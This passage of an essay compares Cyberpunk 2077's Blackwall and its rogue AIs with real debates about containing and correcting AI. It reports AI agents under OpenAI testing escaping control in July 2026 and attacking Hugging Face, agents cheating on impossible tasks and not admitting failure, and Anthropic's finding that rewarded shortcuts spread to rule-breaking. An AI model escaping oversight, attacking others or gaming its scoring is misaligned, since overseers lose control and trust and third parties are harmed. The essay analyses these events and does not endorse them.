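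Soulkiller's victims are also people who have done nothing wrong, and the Blackwall wrongs them by shutting them in with mutated weapons. Alt's refuge gave them some protection, and the Cyberpunk Wiki says she made it a place where all AIs could live among their own kind. Arguments about confining a new AI rarely have to deal with such an injustice because they concern a system that nobody has yet wronged, but they would have to if AIs turned out to have interests of their own.

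The Blackwall is also a quarantine around a region that people have already lost control of, so it resembles the fence around a contaminated site more than a laboratory's test environment. A developer can inspect an AI, switch it off and retrain it, but nobody can do any of this to the AIs in the Old Net, because nobody owns it or can shut down all its servers. The attack on Hugging Face died down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. If the agents had first copied themselves to computers that OpenAI didn't control, the comparison with NetWatch would be much closer.

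Capri, the AI in *Edgerunners 2*, fits arguments about containing real AI better than any of the AIs behind the Blackwall. She is a company's product, and her dependence on a human host is an example of what Bostrom calls capability control. The company was working to undo its own precaution when it searched for compatible hosts.

### Whether anyone tries to make the AIs trustworthy

Almost no one in the main story considers changing what the AIs want. NetWatch contains or hunts them, governments and companies restrict or license them, and the Voodoo Boys hope for the AIs' gratitude.

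The 1990s tabletop books come closer to the real arguments. Their Net has psychoanalysts for AIs, who presumably tried to find out what was going on in an AI's mind, and AIs respectable enough to help the Supreme Court. But the gamemaster gives each AI its personality, so the question of how its makers could have built a trustworthy one never comes up in play.

A side story in *Cyberpunk 2077* hints at why correcting an AI is an awkward subject in this setting. Delamain, the AI that runs the taxi company, hires V to bring back several cabs that have developed their own personalities. V can reset the system, which restores the old Delamain and wipes out the new minds. V can also destroy its core to free them, or merge them with it. Resetting is the nearest the player gets to correcting an AI, and it feels like killing somebody. The setting's AIs are already characters when the player meets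 them, so rewriting their aims looks much like what Bartmoss did to his neighbours. Real developers mostly correct an AI's aims before it is recognisably someone who could be wronged, though it's uncertain how long that will remain true.

At OpenAI, an agent that cared about doing what the testers intended would have reported that its task was impossible and stopped. According to Financiarul, an analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent caught cheating got the same failing mark as one that admitted failure, so cheating carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour. In a separate experiment, Anthropic, a rival developer, found that a model repeatedly rewarded for taking shortcuts became more willing to break rules in new situations. If these findings hold up, some of the bad behaviour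 comes from how people reward the models, and changing the rewards would help in a way that stronger containment can't.

### Who has made the comparison

The clearest published comparison comes from the Polish news site naTemat. In September 2026 it argued that *Cyberpunk 2*, the sequel CD Projekt Red is developing, should make the Blackwall central, because AI had been only background to V's story and the plot could now draw on real events. It quotes a Guardian report on the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks what AI users post on X. Reports of AI slipping out of control nearly doubled from June to July, to more than 300. However, Hugging Face's disclosure came in mid-July, and people probably post more about such incidents when one is in the news.

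Other writing connects the game to real AI more loosely. Hidden Complexity's *A walk towards (a cyberpunk) dystopia* is by a writer who has for nearly two years told readers of his AI articles to play the game or watch videos about its world. *A Cyberpunk 2077 perspective on the prediction and understanding of future technology* (2023) compares the game's inventions with real research. It treats self-aware AI as a goal for research, which is nearly the opposite of what NetWatch would advise, and mentions alignment as one of the ethical topics to discuss on the way.

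No AI safety researcher appears to have used the Blackwall as an example in published work, and there is no sign that the game has influenced research on containment. A shared stock of ideas better explains the resemblances, since *Neuromancer* already had police who kept AIs within limits and an AI that got people to free it.

Critics have mostly discussed whether the game is relevant to the present. Yumol thinks *Phantom Liberty* doesn't connect its themes to real life today. Night City's government has exterminated the birds, so a player in Los Angeles can feel relieved that things aren't so bad at home, while police budgets there keep rising. Her complaint was fair when she made it, but it fits the AI plot less well after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another company. The game's writers could not have known about this, so they deserve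 credit for choosing a good subject rather than for predicting the incident.

Jeffrey Parkin compares the fiction with the real world, but he focuses on politics and poverty. In *Cyberpunk 2025*, he compares the 1988 timeline, in which one American in six is homeless by 1996, with a real homelessness rate of about 0.2% in 2024.

Mike Pondsmith calls his world a warning, and his examples are also about power. In the BBC's *Cyberpunk 2077 a 'warning' about the future*, he worries about big companies and inequality. In VGC's *Creator explains why Cyberpunk is ‘inherently political’*, he asks how to ensure that the right people use technology responsibly, and whether corporations should structure people's lives. He also calls technology a leveller, because good scanners meant his small company no longer needed expensive printers. Neither interview mentions AI escaping. But his question about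 who uses the technology applies to President Myers, and it would matter just as much if every AI were perfectly obedient.

The video game's developers have talked about AI mainly as a way of making games. In PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk's quest director says CD Projekt Red has experimented with generative AI*, Paweł Sasko says generative AI tools have a "gigantic, really long way to go" before they match human writing and acting. Michał Nowakowski, an executive at the company, expects to see games made entirely by AI but doubts that they are the right direction, according to Insider Gaming (2026).

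The most revealing remark about the AIs inside the story comes from Patrick Mills, who wrote the first design document for the bunker mission. He says in Sameteem's *How Cyberpunk 2077 Phantom Liberty became a survival horror game* that he wanted to do "something Eldritch horror". That kind of horror, which goes back to H. P. Lovecraft, depends on beings that people can't understand, so the mission would not have worked if an engineer had figured out why the Cerberus was hunting V and how to make it stop wanting to.
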